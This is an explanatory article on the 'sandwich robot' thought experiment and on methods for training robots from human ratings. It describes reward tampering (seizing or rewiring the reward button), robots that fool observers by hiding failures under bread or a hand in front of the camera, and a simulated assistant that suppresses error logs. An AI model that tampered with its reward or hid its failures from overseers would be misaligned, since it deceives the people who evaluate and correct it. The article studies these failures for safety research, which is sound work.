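# Training a robot to make a sandwich with human ratings, and why it may go for the reward button

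## The sandwich robot and the terms needed to discuss it

The sandwich robot is a thought experiment from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing things their makers did not intend. It concerns reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. In the thought experiment, a person gives the reward, and the program becomes capable enough to interfere with how it is given. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term risks of AI, presented it at the EA Global conference in 2016. The written version, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, appeared in February 2017.

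### Taylor's example

One way to train an AI system to make a sandwich, Taylor said, is to connect the system to a robot in a room full of sandwich ingredients and have the robot carry out a sequence of actions. A human observer then rates how close the robot came to making a sandwich. This rating determines the robot's reward and is the only part of the training that specifies the goal of making a sandwich.

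This is a reasonable way to teach a weak robot, but Taylor worried about a strong one. She argued that if the system is capable enough, the setup "gives it an incentive to take away the reward button and press it itself", since pressing the button produces a reward whether or not the robot has made a sandwich. Her text mentions only ratings before this point, but the button is presumably the device the observer uses to enter them, a physical object like the bread and the knife.

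Here, a system has an "incentive" to do something if doing it brings more expected reward than the alternatives. The word doesn't imply that the machine is greedy. Taylor was describing the best action according to reinforcement learning theory, if people keep training systems this way until they are far more capable than those of 2016. She made no prediction about any robot that existed then.

She asked whether people can train systems that keep getting better at producing a sandwich as they become more capable, "without ever reaching a tipping point" where doing something else earns more reward. She called this the problem of generalizable environmental goals.

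The button problem is narrower than the problem of making the robot safe. It was one of six problems in the talk, and solving it would leave some of the others unsolved. Suppose the robot's goal really is to make a sandwich, not to get the button pressed. Walking over and making one might succeed 99.9% of the time, failing only if somebody switches the robot off first. A plan that also keeps people away from the switch might raise the figure to 99.9999%, so a robot with exactly the right goal could still get in its operators' way. The goal itself can also be flawed, because a microscopic or toxic sandwich technically satisfies it. MIRI's text puts these problems under separate headings.

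### Reinforcement learning with one robot

A *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does, and training consists of changing that rule. A kitchen robot's inputs are mostly camera images and its joint positions, and its outputs are movements of its arms and grippers.

An *episode* is one training attempt. It starts with the room reset, so the bread is back in its bag and the counter is clean, and runs to a fixed end. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the kinds of action that led to high reward more likely.

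The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Many algorithms count later reward for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives sixty steps later counts for 0.99⁶⁰ of its face value, or about 55%. In Taylor's setup there is a single reward at the end of the episode, so the return is simply the observer's rating, shrunk a little for every step the robot took to get there.

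The *horizon* is how far ahead training counts reward. If training adds up reward only within five-minute episodes, whatever happens after the five minutes doesn't affect the return. With a horizon of a whole day of sandwich-making, an action that wastes the morning can still be worthwhile if it brings enough extra reward in the afternoon. The horizon matters a good deal for the button because seizing it takes time.

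The *reward channel* is everything between the sandwich and the number that reaches the learning algorithm. It includes the observer's eyes and judgement, the button, the wiring behind it, and the software that records the press. The number is the algorithm's only information about how good the sandwich is. Every part of the channel is also part of the world, so a sufficiently capable robot could act on it.

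### Goals about the room and goals about the inputs

MIRI had already described the problem in its 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of goal. An *environmental goal* is about the state of the world, such as a sandwich being in the room. A *sensory goal* is about the system's own inputs, such as a camera image of a sandwich. "Tricking your sensors into perceiving that a sandwich is in the room", they write, is not the same as having a sandwich there.

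Reward is on the sensory side because the system receives it as a number, just as it receives pixel values from the camera. The standard objective of reinforcement learning, maximising discounted reward over time, is therefore a sensory goal, even if the designer wanted the robot to make a sandwich.

The agenda describes two ways one might train a system to put food in a room. In one, people place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings from food as good and all other readings as bad. In the other, a person in the room presses a special button whenever there is food, and each press gives the system reward. Suppose the system finds a way to produce an object that weighs the right amount and looks a lot like a sandwich from where the camera and the person are. The system cannot learn from the training data that this is wrong. In every example, "there is food here"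 and "the scale, the camera and the person all register food" were either both true or both false, so the data fit both goals equally well.

Taylor and colleagues think that adding more sensors in awkward places, and making each harder to deceive, is unlikely to work for highly capable systems, because it pits the designers' ingenuity against the system's. They would prefer a system whose learned goal gives a low score to the plan "fool all the sensors at once", even when such a plan is available. They sketch a way to build one by scoring the state of the room in the system's own model of the world.

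They also make a bolder claim, that the entire problem of reward hacking comes from failing to specify suitable environmental goals. By reward hacking they mean that an AI system takes control of the physical mechanism that dispenses reward and alters it. The claim is plausible under that narrow definition, because a robot whose goal is the sandwich gains nothing from a button that produces no sandwiches. Many people use the term more broadly, for any high score that misses the point of the task. The claim is then harder to accept, because the toxic sandwich is a real object in the robot's environment.

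### The apricot on the plate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the agenda's four authors, worked through a parallel case on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, the task is to put one apricot on a plate. The system receives video from a camera pointed at the room, and a reward signal from an observer who presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. As long as presses and apricots coincide, all is well, and learning to make the signal 1 instead of 0 is the same thing as learning to put out apricots. Yudkowsky lists four ways in which they can come apart:

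1. The system makes cheap fake apricots that the observer takes for real ones.
2. The system gains control of the physical button.
3. The system changes the relation between the button and what it receives, for instance by rewiring the button so that it registers a press when nobody has touched it.
4. The system gains control of the incoming signal itself, for instance by writing a 1 directly into the memory where the reward arrives.

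The fake apricot is a case of *fooling the observer*. She still does the rating and the equipment still works, but she rates a bad result highly because the system controls what she perceives. Taking the button, rewiring it and overwriting the signal are all *reward tampering*, in which the system seizes or alters the reward channel so that reward no longer depends on the task. To fool the observer, a sandwich robot must still make something that looks like a sandwich, and a closer inspection may expose the fake. Once a robot has tampered with the channel, it doesn't have to make anything, and the observer may be unable to do anything about the reward even if she knows there is no sandwich.

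Yudkowsky traces all four failures to one source. The designers intended a real apricot to be the only effective way to bring about the reward, but a sufficiently capable system has other ways. He concludes that a reward button does not scale as a method of aligning such systems.

He also proposed a toy problem, untested when he wrote it down, that makes Taylor's tipping point precise. Let E₁ equal 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let E₂ through Eₙ describe the rest of the environment. Some of these other variables represent interference with the reward. In an initial phase, training confines the system's actions to a narrow range in which the interference variables always stay at zero, and while they do, the reward R equals E₁. Once the system's actions are no longer limited, it can move the interference variables away from zero. At some of their values, it receives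 reward with no apricot on the plate, and more easily than by fetching one.

Yudkowsky expects ordinary training to produce apricots in the early phase and interference afterwards. The designers instead want a system that uses its wider range of action to put out apricots more effectively. Nothing in the early phase favours one outcome over the other, since every reward the system received then was consistent with both. In the toy problem, interference is easier than the task by stipulation, but whether this holds for an actual robot depends on the task, the button and the people guarding it.

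### What kitchen robots can do now

Taylor's room was hypothetical in 2016. Robots have since made sandwiches, though they learned to do it in a different way from hers.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published fifteen household challenges for robots, graded bronze, silver and gold. That December, Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose models for controlling robots, published its attempts at them. One silver task was to make a peanut butter sandwich. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) rates this as harder than using a key, the gold task in the same category, because the robot has to scoop with a knife, spread with delicate force and then finish the sandwich carefully. Across the challenge tasks, the company's robots averaged a 52% success rate and 72% task completion. There is no separate figure for the sandwich.

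Physical Intelligence started with its π0.6 model, already trained on a large and varied body of robot data, and fine-tuned it on each task, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. A standard vision-language model, trained on images and text but no robot data, succeeded at none of the tasks after the same fine-tuning. To produce the task data, a person operates the robot by remote control through the task hundreds of times, and the model learns from the recordings, as Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robot has no sense of touch, so it judges how hard it is pressing by watching the knife bend and the bread give way. Holson had expected the hardest challenges to take a year or more, but the company finished eleven of the fifteen within months. He adds that the same robot might fail on a different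 table in different light.

A robot that learns this way copies demonstrations. No observer rates the robot during that fine-tuning, so there is no reward button for it to go for. The company does use reinforcement learning elsewhere, to make its robots faster and more reliable at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso.

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gave the π0.6 model a memory so that it could handle jobs of up to fifteen minutes. One part of the system keeps a short written summary of what the robot has done and picks the next step. Another part turns that step into movements with the help of the last few seconds of video. With this system, a robot could make a grilled cheese sandwich. It earned one point each for assembling the sandwich in the pan, cooking each side for between thirty seconds and three minutes, flipping it, and plating it. Another test was cleaning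 a kitchen, a job of about eight subtasks, with ten attempts per policy. A version without memory did poorly at these long jobs. It also did no better than chance when asked to fetch an object that a person had hidden in one of four drawers.

All this is impressive manipulation, but it involves little planning. Another sandwich robot, in *KEMO* (2026), starts with three slices of bread and a tray already laid out on a table, and its instruction names every step from the salad sauce to the last slice. Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.7, can attempt tasks it never saw in training. Yet when the company told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, according to *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Sergey Levine, one of the company's founders, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence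 a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* that nobody can simply tell the robot to go and make some toast.

Researchers can instead use a general-purpose AI model to do the planning, but then handling objects becomes a problem. *RoboQuest* (October 2026) tested three such models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as robot controllers. In tests of single skills, the models picked up an object from a counter and put it down elsewhere in 90 to 95% of trials, but opened a drawer or cabinet in only 30 to 60%.

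Taylor assumes much more than this. Her robot has to represent the observer, the button and the wiring as parts of its surroundings, work out that controlling them would bring more reward than any sandwich, and carry out that plan against a person who would object. None of these kitchen robots has shown anything close to these abilities.

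## Turning an observer's judgement into a reward

Taylor's setup relies on an observer's ratings for the reward. An engineer could instead write the reward as a formula, which would take far less human effort because a computer can evaluate it millions of times. But for a physical task, it is easy to write a formula that a robot can satisfy without doing the task as intended.

In Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019), Stanford robotics researcher Erdem Biyik describes programming a robot arm to grasp a cylinder and hold it in the air. His formula required the hand to be closed, the cylinder to be above a certain height, and the hand to be at the same height as the cylinder. The robot rolled the cylinder to the edge of the table, hit it upward and made a fist next to it in the air, which briefly met all three conditions. Biyik could have added a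 fourth condition about contact between hand and cylinder, but that would have dealt only with the failure he had already seen. A sandwich would need a much longer list of conditions. For example, "cheese between two slices of bread" is also true of cheese that is still in its wrapper. The main reason to ask an observer is that they would give that sandwich a low rating even if nobody had thought of wrappers beforehand.

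Demonstrations also avoid the need for a formula, but they can leave the goal unclear. In the Stanford group's study, people steered a robot arm until it pointed at a spot on the ground, keeping it low and clear of an obstacle. After half an hour of demonstrations, the arm tried the task by itself. It avoided the obstacle but pointed straight up instead of at the spot. The researchers then combined the demonstrations with questions about which movements people preferred, and about 80% of people liked the result better than what demonstrations alone had produced.

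### A button pressed while the robot works

The most direct method is for the observer to watch the robot and press a button when things go well or badly. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), trainers had two keys, worth +1 and −1, and could express stronger approval by pressing more often. The observer needs no programming skill, and the robot gets feedback long before the sandwich is finished.

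By the time the observer reacts to a dropped slice of bread, the robot is already doing something else, which makes it hard to match her rating to the right action. Knox and Stone use a method called TAMER, which divides the credit for each press among the robot's recent actions, according to how likely the observer is to have been reacting to each one. TAMER then learns from these data to predict the reward she would give for any action in any situation. A learned program that predicts the observer's rating and supplies reward in her place is called a *reward model*, and most of the methods below use one.

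The main drawback is that the observer has to watch everything the robot does while she trains it. Live feedback therefore suits short tasks with few possible actions. One of Knox and Stone's test tasks was a maze of 30 cells.

### One rating per attempt

A single rating at the end, as in Taylor's setup, takes less effort and lets the observer judge the finished sandwich. But the learning algorithm must then infer from one number which of hundreds of movements mattered.

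Observers also differ in how they use a scale. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, deal with this by using only the order of the ratings. (This is Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta, not Jessica Taylor.) Their method, R4, takes one attempt from each rating class, adds up the reward that the reward model predicts for each attempt, and ranks the attempts by these totals. Training then reduces the loss

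L = (1/n) Σ (rankᵢ − ratingᵢ)²

where n is the number of rating classes. Suppose the observer gives three attempts the ratings 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero once the ranks match the ratings. The method never assumes that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good".

Eight people tested R4, each giving 100 ratings to recorded behaviour on one or both of two simulated tasks: a jointed arm that reaches for a target and a robot that hops on one leg. Participants chose how many rating classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to behaviour that the simulator scored about the same. Even so, policies trained with R4 learned faster and ended with higher scores than those trained with an earlier rating method. Participants rated their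 workload as low, at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study is small and uses simple simulated robots, and the method's theoretical guarantee assumes that observers never make mistakes. Still, it involved real people, which is less common than one might expect. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on anyone but themselves.

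### Comparisons of two clips

An observer who compares two attempts doesn't need a scale at all. The best-known version of this method is from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A system of that kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can sit through. They therefore collected a small number of human answers, fitted a reward model to them, and let the reward model rate everything else. Three processes ran side by side:

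1. The policy acted in the simulated environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the predicted reward.
2. The system picked pairs of clips from the resulting behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person. She chose the better clip, called them equal, or said that she couldn't compare them.
3. The system refitted the reward model to all the answers so far.

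To fit a reward model to comparisons, one needs a rule that connects reward to choice. If R₁ is the total reward that the model predicts over the first clip, and R₂ the total over the second, the rule is

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give 50%, while totals of 2 and 1 give about 73% for the first clip. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. If the person preferred the second clip in this example, fitting would lower R₁ and raise R₂. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps a few mistakes from distorting the model.

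On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do a series of backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from about 900 answers that took a person less than an hour to give. Learning from comparisons later became a common part of training large language models.

Comparing short clips works less well for a sandwich than for a backflip. A backflip is visible in a clip of a second or two, but an observer can learn little about a sandwich from a clip of a knife in a jar. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem with the Atari game Qbert, where short clips can be confusing and the policy never learned to beat the first level from human answers. Longer clips would help, but each answer would require more viewing time. If both sandwiches are ruined, the observer can call them equal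 but has no way to say that they are bad. Some participants in the Stanford study also struggled with questions in which the two options looked the same or seemed irrelevant to the task. The observer can also judge only what the clip shows, and for this reason a simulated robot hand in 2017 was rewarded for merely appearing to grasp.

### Success labels and a learned value function

Physical Intelligence, the company behind several of the kitchen robots described earlier, asks people for something simpler. In the method of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a person labels each episode a success or a failure, and the label determines the reward:

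- 0 at the last step, if the episode succeeded
- −C at the last step, if it failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step

The return of a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps before the end, and a failure scores lower than a slow success. One label covers every requirement, from making the espresso quickly to not spilling it.

A label at the end of the episode doesn't reveal which movement caused the failure. For this, Amin and colleagues train a *value function*, a second learned program that looks at the camera images and the instruction and predicts the return from that point on. For a robot on course to succeed, this amounts to guessing how many steps remain. They then calculate the *advantage* of a stretch of N steps:

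A = (reward over the N steps) + (predicted return after them) − (predicted return before them)

Suppose the value function predicts −100 before the robot picks up a slice of bread and −70 ten steps later. The advantage is −10 − 70 + 100 = 20, so the robot is twenty steps ahead of the earlier prediction. If the robot knocks over the jar instead and the prediction falls to −150, the advantage is −60. During training, each action is marked positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, and the policy receives this mark as an extra input. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, and when it runs, the input is set to "positive".

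The company tested the method on real robots. Four robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and by the end the robots were completing about 50% more items per hour. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections, and the rate at which the robots finished boxes doubled over the two rounds.

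Another test used a stricter label, counting a folded shirt as a success only if its collar faced up. The starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the trained policy succeeded 97% of the time. Nobody had to write a formula for locating the collar, but the robots had to make 1,200 attempts, which would take about 67 hours if each ran to its 200-second limit.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still label the episodes, step in to correct mistakes and reset the scene. This is close to what Taylor described, except that people give a yes or no instead of a rating. The bottleneck is now the time that robots and their attendants need to produce something worth judging, rather than the time a person needs to answer a question.

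### A vision-language model as the judge

The cheapest observer is another AI model that watches the video and scores it. For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such judges. Each receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and returns a score from 1 (no progress toward the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement.

They chose a five-point scale after a test in simulation. Policies trained with learned judges that scored progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained with a judge that output only yes or no did considerably worse. Physical Intelligence's use of success labels is consistent with this result, since people supply those labels and the value function estimates progress.

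A judge needs examples of failure, but collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the robot finished the task. Without these artificial failures, the smaller judge's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points on the five-point scale.

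On 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked, the larger judge had the lowest average error of the 22 models tested, at 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini's error was 0.691, and that of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, was 0.906. Every model's accuracy varied across sets of videos, and even the best judge was off by an average of 1.394 points on one set of videos of a two-armed robot.

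Lee and colleagues then used the judge to train a real robot arm on two tasks that the judge had not seen in training. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy with a person's success labels and with Gemini as the judge. They gave each resulting policy 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
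| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger judge | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The new judge was clearly more useful than Gemini, but it didn't do better than a person. It fell short on the drawer task by only two trials out of 20, which could easily be luck. But the human labels did better even though the person could give only a 0 or a 1, while the judge had five levels. Both tasks were also short, at most 70 steps. Making a sandwich is a longer job with several stages, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

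These numbers will soon be out of date. The general-purpose models in the comparison are from 2025, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) already cites newer judges such as Robometer. A judge that costs almost nothing per episode is very appealing to anyone who needs thousands of ratings, even though a policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

### How people give reward

Reinforcement learning treats reward as a measure of how well the robot is doing, but people who give rewards also use them for other purposes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The teachers could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment, and could attach it to a particular object in the kitchen. All but one succeeded.

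People used reward to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, presumably to tell her to pick it up, since the reward makes little sense as feedback on what she had done. The instructions described the messages as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them that way. An observer who presses the button to tell a robot facing the bread to take it is in effect rewarding the robot for facing the bread.

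On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to encourage her, or given up on negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them.

The trainers also changed their behaviour as they learned how Sophie worked. They gave more reward per action as the session went on, and several said in interviews that they did so after realising it helped. The same action could therefore earn different rewards early and late in training, but standard algorithms are designed on the assumption that the meaning of reward stays fixed.

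Rating a finished attempt should remove most of the temptation to give hints, because there is nothing left to guide. It won't necessarily make raters less generous.

### Why the robot might never finish the sandwich

Generosity sounds harmless, but it can teach a robot not to finish. Suppose the observer gives +0.2 for every step on which things are going well and +1 for the finished sandwich, which ends the episode. The robot is holding the last slice of bread. If it puts the slice on top, it receives 1 and nothing more. If it fusses with the lettuce instead, and the observer takes this for progress, it receives 0.2 per step for as long as it continues. With a discount factor of γ, fussing for ever is worth

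0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 20, so the best policy never finishes the sandwich. At γ = 0.7 it comes to about 0.67, which is less than the reward of 1 for finishing, so the best policy puts the bread on. The two are equal at γ = 0.8.

Even if the robot can fuss for a while and then finish, it gets more reward by continuing to delay. With γ = 0.99, finishing after k steps of delay is worth 20 − 19 × 0.99ᵏ, which grows with k. A time limit doesn't help much, because six more steps of encouragement are worth about 1.17, compared with 1 for finishing immediately. In this example, the observer presses the button willingly each time, and the robot never touches it.

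In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) call this the problem of positive circuits. In two earlier experiments with live feedback, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative reward in total. Knox and Stone then took reward models from 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth, and used each model to train new policies with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, a car that never reached the top in the 400 steps allowed. With γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Knox and Stone watched five of the cars trained with γ = 1, and all five were moving in some kind of circuit. The cars that failed generally collected more predicted reward than the ones that succeeded.

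The original trainers had taught a system that considered only immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for one that also considered later rewards. In a later article, Knox and Stone addressed this by having people train each system in a maze with the discount factor being tested. Performance was again best at low discount factors, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit.

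One remedy is to discount future reward steeply. Earlier researchers had mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9 for human reward, which is lower than usual, and Knox and Stone were the first to point this out and explain why it worked. But steep discounting also shortens the robot's horizon. At γ = 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its value, so the observer has to approve nearly every movement. The robot would have little reason to spend time seizing the button, but it would also be bad at planning how to make a sandwich.

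Another option is to let the reward continue after the sandwich is done. In a second version of the maze, reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start without ending the task, so it could keep receiving praise. Policies then did well at any discount factor below 1. The improvement was smaller when the learning algorithm mostly updated its estimates for places near the agent's current position, as many practical algorithms do.

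The observer could also make the final reward large enough to outweigh the rewards for intermediate steps, but with γ = 0.99 it would have to exceed 20, a hundred times her reward for an ordinary good step. It is easier not to reward intermediate steps at all. With Taylor's single rating at the end, the robot gets no reward along the way, and Physical Intelligence's formula penalizes every step, so fussing with the lettuce only lowers the return.

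## When a bad sandwich gets a good rating

Even a single rating at the end is based only on what the observer sees. The top slice of bread hides the filling, ham from the floor looks like ham from the plate, and a painted sponge might look like bread from across the room. So a robot can earn a high rating for a bad sandwich without touching the button or pressuring the observer.

### A slice over the mistakes

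Suppose a good sandwich is worth 1 and a bad one 0. An honest robot succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the filling in view, so the observer sees every failure and gives the robot a mean rating of 0.8. A covering robot's sandwiches are no better, but it always puts a slice on top before she can look. She believes nine in ten closed sandwiches are good and rates each one 0.9, so training favours covering.

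The covering robot also has no reason to keep its success rate at 80%. If the rate drops to 50%, the rating is still 0.9. With a discount factor below 1, leaving out the cheese even increases the robot's return slightly, because the reward arrives a few steps sooner.

A robot that can tell a good filling from a bad one could get an even higher mean rating by showing the good ones and covering only the failures: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Covering only the failures raises the mean rating as long as the observer rates closed sandwiches above 0, while covering everything raises it only if she rates them above 0.8.

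The robot can learn to do this without planning to deceive anyone. Some early attempts will happen to end with a slice of bread over a mess. Those attempts get more reward than a visible mess, so the learning algorithm makes such attempts more common. The ratings climb from 0.8 to 0.98, which looks like progress. Somebody has to open some of the sandwiches to find that the share of good ones is stuck at 80%, or falling.

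### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this happened when people compared clips of a simulated robot to train it to grasp objects. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The equipment recorded people's answers correctly, but from one fixed viewpoint, a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it.

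OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. It said this dealt with the problem but gave no figures. The fix was sensible, but somebody had to notice the trick first, and the lines won't help with tricks that don't involve depth.

A second camera at the side would probably have exposed the hand too. For the sandwich, a camera at counter level could film the filling, and a scale under the plate could detect missing cheese. Each new sensor would rule out some fakes but not others. Cheese still in its wrapper would pass the scale's check, and the camera would miss the wrapper if the gripper blocked its view.

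Extra sensors seem worth having for the kitchen robots of 2026. But Taylor and colleagues consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not discovering some fact or strategy that it could discover. Cameras and scales fall short of this standard because they depend on the robot not discovering how to fool them.

Trainers learn the most from a new sensor, such as a scale, if they leave its readings out of the reward for a while. Once the readings count toward the reward, the robot has an incentive to fool the scale. If ratings keep rising while more and more sandwiches weigh too little, the robot has been fooling the observer.

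### When the observer sees only part of the result

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when people rate behaviour they only partly see. In their model, only the policy has access to the full state of the world. The person forms a belief about what happened from what she sees, and uses it to estimate the return of each attempt. She then chooses between attempts by the same exponential rule that Christiano and colleagues used, but with her estimates in place of the true returns. The learning algorithm treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it maximises how good the attempts look to her.

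If G is the true return of an attempt and G_obs is her estimate, her two possible errors are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimate

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimate

The honest robot causes neither error. The covering robot's good sandwiches, 80% of the total, get 0.9 instead of 1, which is an underestimate of 0.08 when averaged over all its sandwiches. Its bad sandwiches, the other 20%, get 0.9 instead of 0, which is an overestimate of 0.18 when averaged the same way. The difference, 0.10, is the gap between its mean rating of 0.9 and its true success rate of 0.8.

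Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises both the average overestimate and the rating, as the covering robot does relative to the honest one. Their notion of deception requires the policy to systematically cause false beliefs, but it doesn't require intent.

*Overjustification* means that a policy lowers the average underestimate but also lowers the true return. Suppose a suspicious observer rates every closed sandwich 0.5. The robot could pull each sandwich apart to show the filling, which reduces the value of every good sandwich by a tenth. The true return falls from 0.8 to 0.72, but the rating rises from 0.5 to 0.72, so training reinforces pulling sandwiches apart. An observer who is suspicious in order to guard against hidden failures may therefore get overjustification instead.

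Their main theorem is that these two failures are the only possibilities. Take a policy that looks best to the observer but isn't truly best, and compare it with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The proof is short:

1. The policy that looks best has a higher rating and a lower true return than the truly best one.
2. The gap between its rating and its true return is therefore larger.
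3. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so either the overestimate has gone up or the underestimate has gone down.
4. If the overestimate has gone up, the policy shows deceptive inflation, because its rating is also higher. If the underestimate has gone down, it shows overjustification, because its true return is also lower.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether real training gets close to the policy that looks best. It assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and it doesn't cover robots that tell the observer what happened. It also doesn't apply while the covering robot matches the honest one at 80%, because the covering robot is then inflating its rating without making worse sandwiches.

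Lang and colleagues tested their theory on two small software-installation tasks with a simulated human. In one task, an assistant can suppress the error messages of a failed installation, and the human reads only the log. If she rarely suspects that a log without errors hides a failure, the trained assistant hides its errors. The assistant switched to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. This confirms the mathematics but is little evidence of how real people read logs.

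She wouldn't make this mistake if she knew exactly how the robot behaves and how its kitchen works, because she would know that 80% of its covered sandwiches are good and rate them 0.8. Nobody knows that much about a policy that is still changing, but the learning algorithm could account for her limited view. If the trainers know what she infers from a covered sandwich, they can fit a reward model that explains her ratings given those inferences. Lang and colleagues tried this in four settings where the standard method had failed to find the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

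Even if we know exactly what she believes, we can't always work out what she values from her ratings. If ham from the floor and ham from the plate look identical under the bread, we can learn from her ratings only how much she values the mixture she imagines is there. A reward model that rates floor ham far too highly can fit all her answers if it rates plate ham low enough to compensate. More ratings of closed sandwiches won't rule that model out.

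### Cutting the sandwich open

The observer could cut the sandwich open. This is slow and ruins the sandwich, so they might do it for a random tenth of the attempts and rate the rest by eye. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few laborious full checks with many easy partial ones as an alternative to modelling the observer's beliefs.

Occasional checks are a weak deterrent if they only replace the ratings of the sandwiches that get cut open. Suppose she cuts open one sandwich in ten. A robot with a failed sandwich gets 0 if it leaves the sandwich open. If it covers the sandwich, it gets 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.81. To make covering worse than leaving it open, she would have to score a bad covered sandwich below −8.1 when she cuts it open, on a scale where a perfect sandwich gets 1. A penalty that large would also apply to honest mistakes that happened to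 be under the bread, and it might teach the robot not to close sandwiches.

It is better to use the cuts to correct the ratings of uncut sandwiches. If half the covered sandwiches she opens are bad, she should rate covered ones 0.5 from then on. If the robot covers only its failures, every one she opens will be bad and the rating should drop to 0. This removes the reward for hiding mistakes, but the robot can then no longer learn from her ratings of unopened sandwiches whether a particular filling was good. It has to either let her see the filling before the last slice goes on or learn about fillings from the few sandwiches she opens.

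The choice of which sandwiches to cut must be unpredictable and made after the robot has finished. If the robot could tell from a knife on the counter that a check was coming, it could do good work only when it expected a check.

Cutting open a modest number of sandwiches is enough to reveal a large gap between their ratings and their quality. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen sandwiches turn out to be good, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and a mean rating of 0.9 is 2.5 standard errors too high. With 25 sandwiches, the standard error is 8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. It is best to keep some of these results out of the reward, because if all of them feed into it, the robot can learn to make sandwiches that look right in cross-section, and no independent measure remains. Contamination needs a separate test, since cutting a sandwich open doesn't reveal bacteria.

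### A report from the robot

The robot was there when the ham fell on the floor, so the observer might ask it what happened. The general problem is how to train a system to act in ways that its overseer can accurately assess, which Taylor and colleagues call *informed oversight* in their 2016 agenda. One proposal they discuss, from Paul Christiano, is for the system to output a report with each action. For the sandwich, the report might list each ingredient, where it came from and whether anything went wrong.

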